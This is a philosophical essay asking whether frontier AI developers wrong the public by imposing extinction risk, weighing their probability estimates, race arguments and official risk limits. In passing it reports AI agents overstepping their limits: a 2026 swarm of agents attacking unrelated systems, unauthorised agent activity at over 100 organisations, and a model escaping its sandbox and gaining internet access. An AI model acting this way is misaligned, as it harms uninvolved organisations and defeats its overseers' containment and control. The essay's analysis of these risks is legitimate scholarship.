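| Marks, Anthropic | September 2026, public post | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | None given | "The next few years" | None; reports what developers believe |

Other leaders play the danger down. Altman has called the chance of catastrophe "very low" and said that OpenAI's current flagship model, Astra, is not an existential threat. OKDiario's *Es inaceptable asumir un 10% de probabilidades* (2026) counts Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that AI models run on, among those who see the risk differently. Meta's absence from the 2023 statement is harder to interpret, because people decline to sign statements for many reasons.

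### Why the figures are not interchangeable

Only Amodei and Hubinger give percentages of their own, and their estimates are for different events. Hubinger's is for the death of every human. Amodei's is for a disaster on the scale of civilisation, which could leave most people alive, or for things going "really, really badly", which could mean almost anything. If half of the disasters he had in mind fell short of extinction, his 10% to 25% range would become 5% to 12.5% for extinction. *„A harmadik verzió, hogy az AI teljesen függetlenül elkezdi irtani az emberiséget”*, in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, reports both estimates correctly but in one sentence, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that the two men agree.

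The periods also differ. Coxon's "end of the decade" was about four years away in September 2026, while Hubinger was speaking of ten years. The Daily Beast's *AI Insiders Issue Terrifying Warning to All Humanity* says all three Anthropic researchers warned of extinction by 2030, which makes Hubinger's estimate much more alarming than it was. NDTV makes the opposite mistake with Coxon, changing his deadline to "within the next decade".

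It matters even more whether an estimate assumes that superintelligence will be built. Hubinger later explained that current models pose a "low" risk and that he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. His figure therefore has to allow for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence in the next ten years. Suppose he thought there was a 50% chance that someone would. Then an overall risk of 10% would mean a 20% chance of extinction if superintelligence does arrive. Mistaking one figure for the other would overstate or understate the risk by a factor of two.

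In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now rejects the picture of developers rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because careful choices can make the risk very small. The risk does depend on what people do, but uncertainty about what they will do still leaves an overall probability of disaster. If the probability of disaster were 1% with careful choices and 40% without them, and there were a 75% chance of careful choices, the overall probability would be about 11%. For a farmer who has no influence over the companies' choices, this is much like a roll of the dice. If the companies do have influence over the risk, they bear more responsibility than a gambler, who can't control how the dice fall.

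Amodei's range and Hubinger's figure also describe the danger from AI as a whole, not the share that comes from Anthropic. Amodei believes that Anthropic makes the overall risk lower than it would be without the company, so he could accept a 25% chance of disaster and still deny that Anthropic adds to it. Whether his belief is plausible depends partly on what rivals would build anyway.

An employee also doesn't speak for his employer. Hubinger wrote "we", but Anthropic declined to comment on the posts, according to International Business Times. In its official assessment from August 2026, Anthropic called the risk of catastrophic harm from AI doing automated research low, though it was "less confident" of this than before. That doesn't contradict Hubinger, because the assessment covered Anthropic's models and he was worried about later systems. Coxon's and Marks's statements are even further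 from a company's position, since both were reporting what other people think.

### Evidence of risk and measure of recklessness

A stated probability can be used as evidence of how large the risk is. Hubinger works on alignment and sees systems that outsiders don't, so his view deserves some weight, but not too much, because nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction. His views and those of Coxon and Marks aren't independent, because all three worked at the same company and presumably heard many of the same arguments.

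The same estimate also bears on what the speaker may do, given what he believes. Suppose a hunter thinks there is a 10% chance that the shape behind a bush is a child, and he shoots anyway. The shape is a tree stump, and a better-informed hunter would have put the chance at 1%. The first hunter was still reckless, in the ordinary sense of knowingly taking a serious risk with somebody else's life without a good enough reason, because he was willing to accept what he thought was a 10% chance of killing a child.

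This argument from admission lets critics hold developers to their own estimates without having to show that the estimates are right, which is useful when nobody knows the true figure. But it can't support the whole charge that developers wrong the people exposed to the risk. A man who sticks pins into a doll because he thinks there is a 10% chance that this will kill his neighbour shows contempt for the neighbour's life. It is doubtful that he has wronged the neighbour, though, because there was never any reason to think that dolls can kill. Critics therefore still need some evidence of real danger, even if the developers' number need not be accurate.

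Applying the argument to particular people gives mixed results. Altman said in the Fortune interview that nobody should take a 10% risk of killing everyone, and that OpenAI has not and would not, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. If he sincerely believes the odds are very low, he isn't reckless by his own standard. But he also says that no lab, including OpenAI, has solved alignment, so his defence needs some reason to think that the risk stays very low while alignment remains unsolved.

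In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei calls building AI too fast "reckless" and says that companies must slow down. He told the Security Council that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe, as quoted in The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*. If Anthropic moved faster than he thought safe, its conduct would be reckless by his own standard, whatever the probability of catastrophe. He has also written that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. But he thinks that building AI safely is possible, that stopping would hand the lead to authoritarian states, and that his company reduces the danger. Somebody with good grounds for all of those beliefs would not be reckless, so his admission of a large risk shifts the dispute to whether his grounds are good.

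Hubinger thinks the chance of extinction is above 10% and that no plan exists for preventing it, but his job is to look for one. He can believe that his work lowers the risk even if the industry as a whole raises it. His admission matters more for the people who run Anthropic, because they can no longer say that nobody who understood the problem warned them. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage of training that gives a model most of its general abilities, at the two companies for three years. By his own standards, that work was harder to defend than Hubinger's, and he resigned.

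### Are the warnings marketing?

Some people suspect that AI companies warn their products could end the world in order to make them seem powerful. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) discussed this suspicion on the day the 2023 statement appeared. After the September posts, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, said that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" ahead of the stock-market listings that Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to seek. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, meaning an attempt to get rules written in its own favour.

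The companies' lobbying gives the suspicion some support. TechCentral.ie points out that Altman and Musk, along with Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, attended a meeting of G20 technology ministers at which the US government promoted a hands-off approach to regulation. It is odd to warn of extinction and attend a meeting where lighter rules are promoted in the same month, but attendance is weak evidence of what anyone believes.

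There is also evidence against the suspicion that the warnings are advertising. Amodei was already working on AI risk in 2016, before Anthropic existed. Hall herself responded to the posts by pleading with investors to stay away from the company. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of everything happening with safety, though Anthropic kept to its plans for a listing.

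Some people think the companies say too little about the risk. Coxon claims that executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and express fear in private. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that Amodei admits AI might kill everyone but warns readers against taking this too seriously or saying it too plainly. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) does urge readers to "avoid doomerism", meaning treating doom as inevitable or thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. In September, CBS News (2026) used his remark that "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks as the headline of an interview. Since he was calling for a slowdown, he presumably meant that companies had understated the risks.

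If a speaker doesn't believe his own warning, the warning is weak evidence about the risk and doesn't show that he is reckless. He has frightened people about their lives to sell something, which is a different wrong and would not support step 3. The marketing objection therefore matters to the argument from admission. But it would have to hold for each speaker separately, and it is least plausible for Coxon, who no longer had an employer to promote.

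### Are they guesses?

Altman told the reporter in July that anyone who could put an exact number on doomsday must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future. He has a point. Hubinger's ">10%" is a poor measurement of the risk because it is a round number with no upper limit, and Hubinger didn't show how he arrived at it. Surveys of outside experts may not be much better.

Altman's answer has the same weakness. "Very low" is also an estimate, even without a figure, and if nobody knows how to estimate the chance of extinction, it is unclear how he knows that it is low. People with experience of similar cases can reasonably judge something unlikely without saying how unlikely, as most do with burglaries, but nobody has experience of building a superintelligence.

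Calling the figures guesses doesn't excuse the people who make them either. A man who picks up a revolver without knowing whether it is loaded can only guess at the danger, and that is a reason for him not to point it at anyone. A developer that thinks a catastrophe is a serious possibility and can't rule it out is in a similar position, and a precise probability would add little to the case against it. The comparison has a limit, because we know that revolvers kill people and have no such record for AI. A developer whose guess rested on nothing would be more like the man with the doll, but the developers' worries have some basis. Amodei, for instance, cites the July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

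### Does the argument punish candour?

Critics can quote Hubinger's post against Anthropic, but they have no such statement to quote from a company whose employees say nothing in public. If admissions count as evidence of wrongdoing, lawyers will tell developers to keep their worries to themselves, and the public would lose some of its best information about the danger. Speaking up was already hard in 2023, according to the preamble to that year's extinction statement, which said that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023).

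This is not a serious problem, because developers are answerable for what they ought to have found out as well as for what they believed. Someone who throws a brick without checking who is below can't use their ignorance as an excuse, and neither can a developer. A developer that dismisses the risk of catastrophe therefore has to show that it investigated the risk properly. By 2026 it could hardly claim that the question had never come up, since the heads of three of its competitors had signed a public statement about extinction in 2023.

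A company therefore gains less by staying silent than it might seem. If it investigated, found a serious risk and kept quiet, it is more at fault than a candid company, because it also withheld information from the people in danger. If it never investigated, it is at fault for not doing so. Silence makes the company's state of mind harder for an accuser to prove, but it doesn't make the company's conduct any better.

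A company that dismisses the risk may also turn out to be right. If a proper investigation would have shown that the risk was tiny, a company that did not investigate was careless but exposed people to very little danger. Judging a developer by what it ought to have found out can therefore clear it or condemn it, depending on the available evidence about AI and not on its leaders' public statements.

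A candid company has to meet this standard too. General warnings about superintelligence don't show whether a particular new model is dangerous, and outside testing is one way to find out. CBS News reported in September that Anthropic had not shared its latest model with testing bodies outside the United States, including Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested OpenAI's Astra the week before. Anthropic may have had good reasons and may have tested the model thoroughly in other ways, but its employees' frankness about extinction does not replace outside testing.

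## What companies' conduct shows about who exposes whom, and since when

The charge is that developers are already wronging everyone alive, but most of the danger developers describe would come from systems nobody has built yet. If people are already exposed to that danger, something that exists today must be exposing them. It could be the models now in use, the training runs under way, or the race towards more capable systems, considered as one continuing programme.

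### What "already" can mean

Models in use are the weakest candidate, at least if the feared outcome is death on a large scale. Hubinger thinks current models pose a low risk. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But he was writing about somewhat later systems, and his estimate was of financial damage, not deaths.

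Training runs are a better candidate, because a model can do damage before anyone sells it. But people would then be exposed to danger while a company trained a dangerous model and safe again once it gave up. Outsiders can't see when a run begins, so they couldn't tell whether the company was wronging them on a given day.

The developers' fears best fit the continuing programme of raising money, buying computing power, hiring researchers and using each model to help build the next. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is talking about where that work is heading. On this reading, people's present exposure is the chance that the programme ends in catastrophe.

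A developer can object that it could still stop before the dangerous step. Suppose A leaves home with a revolver, meaning to play Russian roulette on B, who is asleep across town. A may lose his nerve on the way. If there is a 60% chance that he goes through with it and a one-in-six chance that the gun then fires, B already faces a 10% chance of death. On the evidence-based sense of risk, A imposed that risk by setting out. But if he turns back halfway, it is much less clear that he has wronged B, because the danger depended on A's own choice and he chose well.

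A developer may not know which step is the dangerous one, whereas A, on his walk, knows when he has reached B's bed, so the companies are less like A than they would like us to think. Amodei has promised to stop if safe AI proves impossible, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice this in time, or to stop once he has noticed. An option to stop lowers the risk only as far as the developer is likely to use it. If the programme would carry a 10% risk without that option, and the developer would notice the danger and stop in half of the dangerous cases, people still face a 5% risk.

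Philosophers disagree about whether someone deciding what to do now should take her own later failings into account. Possibilists say she should take the first step of the best course open to her, while actualists say she should consider what she would actually do afterwards. A possibilist could approve of training the next model because the company can stop afterwards, but an actualist would want to know whether it will. The people at risk have good reason to side with the actualist, since they can't make the company stop.

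Some of what a company does also cannot be undone. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its rivals would keep whatever they had learned from it and any money they had raised to catch up.

Other people's choices also lie between today's work and any catastrophe. We usually don't blame a shop for a stabbing with a kitchen knife it sold, but we do blame a man who leaves a loaded revolver in a school playground, because he could see what was likely to follow. AI developers can see how their rivals will respond. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed in July, describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Each company knows that its own progress adds to the pressure on the others.

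The programme has no clear start date. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology in bacteria. His argument is about what a pause would have achieved, not whether the work was already leading somewhere dangerous. But he also thinks that progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, because AI now helps to build its successors. The claim that frontier development already wrongs the world's population was hard to defend in 2023, but it is much easier to defend now that the people doing the work describe the dangerous stage as close.

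### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's swarm of agents attacked several systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei notes that the incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but he thinks a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could have caused a catastrophe. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

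The number of affected organisations has since grown. In October, OpenAI said it had told more than 100 of them about unauthorised activity by its agents (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, The Straits Times).

These organisations can complain without relying on a theory of risk. When an agent has entered a company's systems without permission, the company can name the intruder and calculate the cost of the cleanup. A farmer in Malawi can't do either, and other people's complaints, however many, don't give her one of her own.

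She uses the incidents as evidence about step 1. They show that AI agents can act against people who have nothing to do with the developer, and that developers have not reliably prevented this. OpenAI can reply that it acted responsibly by finding the activity, containing it and telling those affected. That reply would be stronger if outsiders had confirmed that the safeguards now work. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

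We can't estimate the probability of catastrophe from any of this. An agent that breaks into a computer it should have left alone is far less dangerous than one that kills people, and we can't measure that gap from these incidents.

### What the pauses show

OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused again in September because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The second pause ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

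Anthropic's pause did not follow an incident. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. He said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

No law or treaty forced the companies to make these decisions. In February, Russell had said that the head of every main AI company wants to disarm but can't do so "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove him (reported by Bove). That now looks too strong, at least for short pauses. Amodei kept his job, and Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of his announcement. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the sceptical blog Tech Trenches, points out that index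 funds had to buy the stock that day. The rise therefore doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but they evidently didn't panic.

A company that can stop for six weeks may not be able to stop for six years. Both companies kept releasing frontier models in the autumn, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, even if Anthropic stopped all work for six weeks, it would make about 1.8 times the previous year's progress in the other 46.

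Outsiders can't verify how long Anthropic's delay was, because nobody else saw the original start date. Tech Trenches still believes the company moved something, because Anthropic had mentioned the delay in its prospectus in October, where a false statement carries legal risk.

The developers' position is harder to excuse because they can stop, just as a driver who has just shown that his brakes work can't plead that he had no choice. The pauses also do little to answer Maheshwari and Nyholm's complaint about unchecked power, because the companies decide for themselves when each pause ends. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

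### "Someone else would build it"

The companies also say in their defence that quitting for good would achieve little, because a rival would build the same systems. Suppose ten companies together create a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and if one left, the chance would fall to 9.8%. That company could truthfully say its exit would remove only a fiftieth of the danger.

The company still adds 0.2 percentage points, or 1 in 500, to every person's risk of death. That is 1,000 times the 1 in 500,000 threshold that Smith used for illustration, and across eight billion people it comes to 16 million expected deaths. If a stranger pointed a 500-chamber revolver with one round in it at you, hearing that nine others were doing something similar would not reassure you. The race reply therefore makes the company's contribution look small only in comparison with the total risk.

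The reply gets stronger as the marginal contribution shrinks, possibly to zero. If the other nine companies would hire the departing company's staff and win its customers, its exit might change nothing. Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when more than enough causes are in place to bring it about. Suppose two men, acting separately, shoot B at the same moment, and either wound alone would have killed him. Neither shot made a difference, given the other, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody wronged B.

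The same difficulty arises with the ten companies, whose marginal contributions add up to only 2 percentage points. If the risk would vanish when all ten stopped, the companies together created all of it, but their marginal contributions leave out the other 8 points. The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act makes no difference by itself. One could extend this to risk and hold each company answerable for its share of the total, which would be a 1 in 100 risk if divided equally.

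The 1 in 500 figure measures what a company's departure would achieve, and the company is right to consider it when deciding whether to leave. The 1 in 100 figure is closer to what a person at risk wants to know when she asks who put her in danger. A defender may fairly object that leaving would be a pointless sacrifice, since the company would give up its business for very little while nine others carried on. That objection is about what the company should do next, and it doesn't show that the company has no part in the danger.

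The marginal figure may also be too low for a leading company. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A leader's exit might therefore delay the frontier by only a few months. But Amodei also believes that an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, so even a few months should reduce it somewhat. And if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because it feared killing everyone, governments and rivals would surely notice.

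### Whether a careful company lowers the total

Anthropic makes a more ambitious claim in its own defence, that it lowers the overall risk. If Amodei is right about this, each person is safer than they would be without the company.

Amodei calls his mechanism a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up everyone else. thezvi replies that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards both safer practices and superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade, because he considers even Anthropic's practices far from adequate.

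A more careful company's effect on the overall risk depends on whether it replaces a rival or joins it, and on whether it makes the rival more careful, as a variation on Russian roulette shows. C is going to fire once at B with two rounds in a six-chamber revolver, so B has a 33% chance of dying. If A took C's place and used only one round, B's risk would fall to 17%, and A would have a decent case for stepping in. But Anthropic joined the race alongside OpenAI rather than taking its place. If A and C both fire, B's risk rises to 44%. If A's example then persuades C to remove a round, the combined risk is 31%, slightly below the original 33%.

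So a careful entrant can lower the total danger if its influence on the other companies removes more danger than it adds. Nobody has measured either amount for Anthropic. Amodei's story about recruits is evidence of influence, but he is not a neutral witness, and Anthropic's effect on its rivals' speed is just as hard to observe.

Even if Amodei is right, the defence doesn't cover the companies as a group. Each of the ten might lower the risk given that the other nine exist, because its departure would leave the field to worse companies. But the ten together would still have created the whole risk, so the people at risk would still have a complaint against the group. The natural demand would be that the companies try to stop together.

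### Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years studying AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gives a double-digit probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future, and thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic plays an important part in that. He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person.

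He also thinks that medical and economic gains do not justify building superintelligence with today's understanding of how to make it safe. He suspects this holds even for someone who cares only about herself, because she would probably be better off with a delay of at least a few years. The only viable justification he sees is that someone else might build superintelligence anyway.

From there he argues that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because an AI company can do alignment research on frontier models, share evidence of danger and support regulation in ways that outsiders can't. He feels worse about a world without Anthropic, though he cautions that one must also imagine what its staff would be doing instead. He doesn't think his decision depends on this judgment, because a person can do good work inside an organisation that does harm overall.

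Carlsmith considers the objection that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by competing whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all held back. On this view, perhaps Anthropic should follow the policy it wants everyone to follow, and stop racing. Carlsmith answers that some competitors say they will keep racing regardless, so Anthropic's restraint would not be part of any shared policy.

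That answer was more convincing in 2025 than it is now. In September 2026 the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). They may not act on it. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles, and the proposals depend on companies moving together. But it is now harder for any of them to say that the others would refuse to discuss slowing down.

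A reader of Carlsmith's post commented that it reads like a complete argument against working at Anthropic, followed by the opposite conclusion, and that Carlsmith should have campaigned for an international treaty instead. Carlsmith thinks restraining the whole industry is extremely important, but he isn't convinced that outsiders are always better placed to bring it about. More troubling, he writes in his footnotes that he is wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on the company doing the right thing at great commercial cost, and that he wishes he were more confident it would drop out of the race if that became the right choice. The six-week delay is mildly encouraging on this point, although its cost is unknown.

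Carlsmith's argument suits an employee better than the company. Someone who works on Claude's character can point to the good she does there, and her leaving would not stop the next training run. The people who decide on that run can't use this defense. They have to argue that Anthropic as a whole lowers the risk, which Carlsmith believes with less confidence than he would like.

### The governments' share

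If the best excuse for building superintelligence is that others will, whoever could restrain all the companies at once also bears some responsibility. Russell directed his charge of "dereliction of duty" at governments for this reason. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing all frontier AI development, which they believe do not yet exist. Amodei thinks some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government help. He also argues that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public (Diario TI).

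Bove describes China and the European Union as regulating AI more strictly than India, which has mostly chosen deregulation, or the United States, where the Trump administration has tried to scrap most state-level AI rules. The White House did reach a voluntary accord with six technology companies in September. On 3 December the two sides set deadlines for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The deadlines are some progress, but a company that misses one breaks no law because the accord is voluntary.

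Governments have a familiar duty to protect their own residents from dangerous private conduct, as with building codes and drug approval. Their duty to foreigners is less settled, but a state that lets a factory poison a river is surely answerable to the people downstream, including those across the border. The United States, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, is in that position towards most of the world. Malawi's government, by contrast, can hardly be at fault for failing to stop companies beyond its reach.

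Governments' failure to regulate AI does not excuse the companies. Drunk drivers are still to blame for their accidents when the police ignore drunk driving, even though the police share the blame. Weak regulation does help make the race reply true, since it leaves rivals free to carry on. But a company can rely on that reply only if it did not help keep regulation weak. Amodei has a partial answer to this objection, because he publicly fought a 2025 attempt to stop American states from making their own AI rules. Carlsmith suspects that he would push harder for regulation than Anthropic does.

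Governments, like companies, defend frontier AI development by pointing to their rivals. The White House doesn't want to lose its lead over China, and an American law would not bind Chinese developers. This defense is weaker for a state than for a company, because a state can negotiate with its rival and then enforce the agreement at home. The United States and China have so far taken a small step toward such an agreement by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

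## How large the risk to each person is

A developer can admit that its work endangers people and still deny that it wrongs them, because people endanger one another all the time. In the late 1990s, the use of gas killed about one person in 1.5 million in Great Britain each year, through fires, explosions and carbon monoxide. Electricity carries a yearly risk of death of around one in a million. Both figures come from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which explains how the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, decides which risks to allow. HSE adds that electricity saves many more lives than it takes, for example by heating homes and running life-support machines. In its view, many activities with such small risks have together made people richer, healthier and longer-lived.

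Everyday actions carry a tiny risk of global catastrophe. Häggström points out that whenever he crosses a street, there is some chance that he sets off a chain of events that ends in one, much as a few wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War. He thinks this chance is greater than 10⁻³⁰, and he would hardly be concerned if a new AI model had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation.

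The developer can add that the number of people at risk makes no difference. Your complaint against someone who endangers you depends on what he does to you, and it gets no stronger because he does the same to your neighbours. So if the risk to each person is too small to complain about, none of the eight billion people exposed to it has a complaint. Anyone who wants to avoid the problem of paralysis has reason to accept something like this. But the reply works only if the risk to each person is tiny.

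### From the chance of catastrophe to one person's risk

If a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals its probability, regardless of the population's size. If that probability is 10%, each person faces a 10% chance of dying, whether the world has eight people or eighty billion. By contrast, if a policy were certain to kill one person chosen at random from the world's eight billion, each person's risk would be one in eight billion. If a catastrophe would leave survivors, each person's risk is its probability multiplied by the share of people it would kill, assuming that everyone is equally likely to be among the victims. A 1% chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity therefore gives each person a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying.

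Safety regulators usually set risk limits per year, while developers tend to talk about decades. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years is 10%, slightly less than Hubinger's estimate. If the yearly risk p is constant, the chance of surviving all ten years is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.9 gives p = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%, which is a 1 in 95 chance of death each year.

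According to HSE, a person's risk of dying from all causes averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime, so AI would roughly double it. The proportional increase would be largest for the young, because most ordinary deaths happen in old age. For a healthy twenty-year-old, AI would be by far the most likely cause of death in the coming decade.

A constant yearly risk is a simplification. Hubinger thinks current models pose little danger, so on his view the risk this year is probably well below 1 in 95 and the risk in some later year well above it. If the whole 10% fell in the last five of the ten years, each person's risk would be about 1 in 48 in each of those years. This year's work leads to the more dangerous later systems, so a developer who could truthfully say that this year is fairly safe still wouldn't have answered someone who objects to the whole programme.

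### Official limits

HSE sorts risks into three regions. When an activity endangers the public "in the wider interest of society", HSE treats a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons for keeping the activity. The corresponding limit for workers is 1 in 1,000. HSE regards risks below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Risks in between are tolerable if the people responsible assess them properly, keep them as low as reasonably practicable and review them periodically. Tolerable risk is still the central idea in the framework used by ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator.

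The upper limit resembles the threshold right that Smith discusses, because HSE bases it on the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. But HSE's limit for the public allows a much higher risk than the 1 in 500,000 that Smith used as an illustration.

Russell has proposed a far stricter limit for AI. In pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025 in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, he said that the risk of extinction should be no worse than the background risk from things like asteroids. He said humanity would accept a level "closer to 1 in 100 million per year" as reasonable, as quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He did not present this figure to the jury, because the judge had ruled out testimony about extinction, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI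 Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

| Yearly limit on each person's risk of death | A 10% risk over ten years exceeds it by a factor of | Largest ten-year risk within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, workers: 1 in 1,000 | About 10 | About 1 in 100 |
| HSE, the public: 1 in 10,000 | About 105 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| HSE, broadly acceptable: 1 in 1 million | About 10,500 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Russell, extinction from AI: 1 in 100 million | About 1 million | About 1 in 10 million |

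If Hubinger's figure were a hundred times too high, the risk would still be at about the limit for the public. Altman calls the odds of extinction "very low", but many people would describe a 1% chance that way, and 1% over ten years is ten times the limit. Even one company's marginal contribution could exceed the limit. In the earlier example, a company's departure would cut the total risk from 10% to 9.8%. If those figures cover ten years, the company adds about 1 in 5,000 to each person's yearly risk, which is twice what HSE allows in return for all the benefits of an industrial plant.

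A developer can fairly object that HSE wrote these limits for other purposes. HSE calls them guidelines and warns against treating them as rigid benchmarks. They suit hazards such as those at chemical works, where engineers know a good deal about how things fail, and they don't settle what is morally acceptable. But HSE also says the limits rarely matter in practice, because it set them with the hardest activities to control in mind and most industries do much better. A company that exceeded them a hundredfold would therefore need an unusual justification.

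HSE is also stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. It considers the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit comes from a study of the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. For an accident that kills exactly 50 people, the limit allows an average of one death per century. Applying the same average to an event that kills eight billion people would give a limit of about 1 in 800 billion a year. That number deserves little weight because HSE had nothing close to this scale in mind, but one could defend a stricter limit than Russell's.

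HSE even believes that some consequences are so extreme that no exposure to the hazard is acceptable, however unlikely they are. Taken literally, that would forbid Häggström to cross the street. Russell's asteroid standard avoids this problem, but asteroids have no benefits, and people might reasonably accept a larger risk from something that could also cure diseases. Russell's claim about what humanity would accept is also his own judgment, so his figure is best treated as one demanding proposal. A 10% risk fails even HSE's much looser tests, so the case against it doesn't depend on Russell's figure.

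### When the probability is tiny

Developers might still be right that the risk is very small. Häggström considers a one in a million chance that GPT-5 kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, that amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he doesn't conclude that releasing it would be wrong.

Häggström thinks a result like 8,000 expected deaths deserves very serious weight, but he won't declare the risk forbidden on this basis alone or say how large the benefits would have to be to justify it. He hesitates because of a problem named after Blaise Pascal, who argued that people should bet on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite. If a large enough prize or loss can make up for any improbability, then far-fetched possibilities can determine every decision.

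Counting future generations raises the expected number of deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people could still live on this planet. For a population of that size, a one in a million risk amounts to 10 billion expected deaths. Some of Bostrom's estimates assume that people settle other galaxies or live as computer programs, and these imply trillions of expected deaths even at a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Häggström considers it impractical and unnecessary to bring in longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously, because the deaths of everyone now alive would be reason enough to worry.

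Regulators, however, routinely work with probabilities of one in a million. Suppose a household gadget exposes everyone on earth to an independent one in a million risk of fatal electrocution. The manufacturer can be practically certain in advance that about 8,000 people will die. An AI model with a one in a million chance of killing everyone has the same expected death toll, but it will almost certainly kill nobody. Someone who goes by expected deaths will treat the gadget and the model alike, but someone who asks what the company could say to each person it endangers may treat them differently.

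### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualists ask how large the risk to each person is, because they look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, which uses contractualism to compare charities, illustrates the theory with an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones, a technician, is getting painful electric shocks from the equipment that broadcasts the World Cup final, and the only way to help him is to cut the broadcast for ten minutes. Contractualists compare Jones's complaint with each viewer's, one at a time. No viewer's loss is comparable to Jones's suffering, so they conclude that you should rescue him however many millions are watching.

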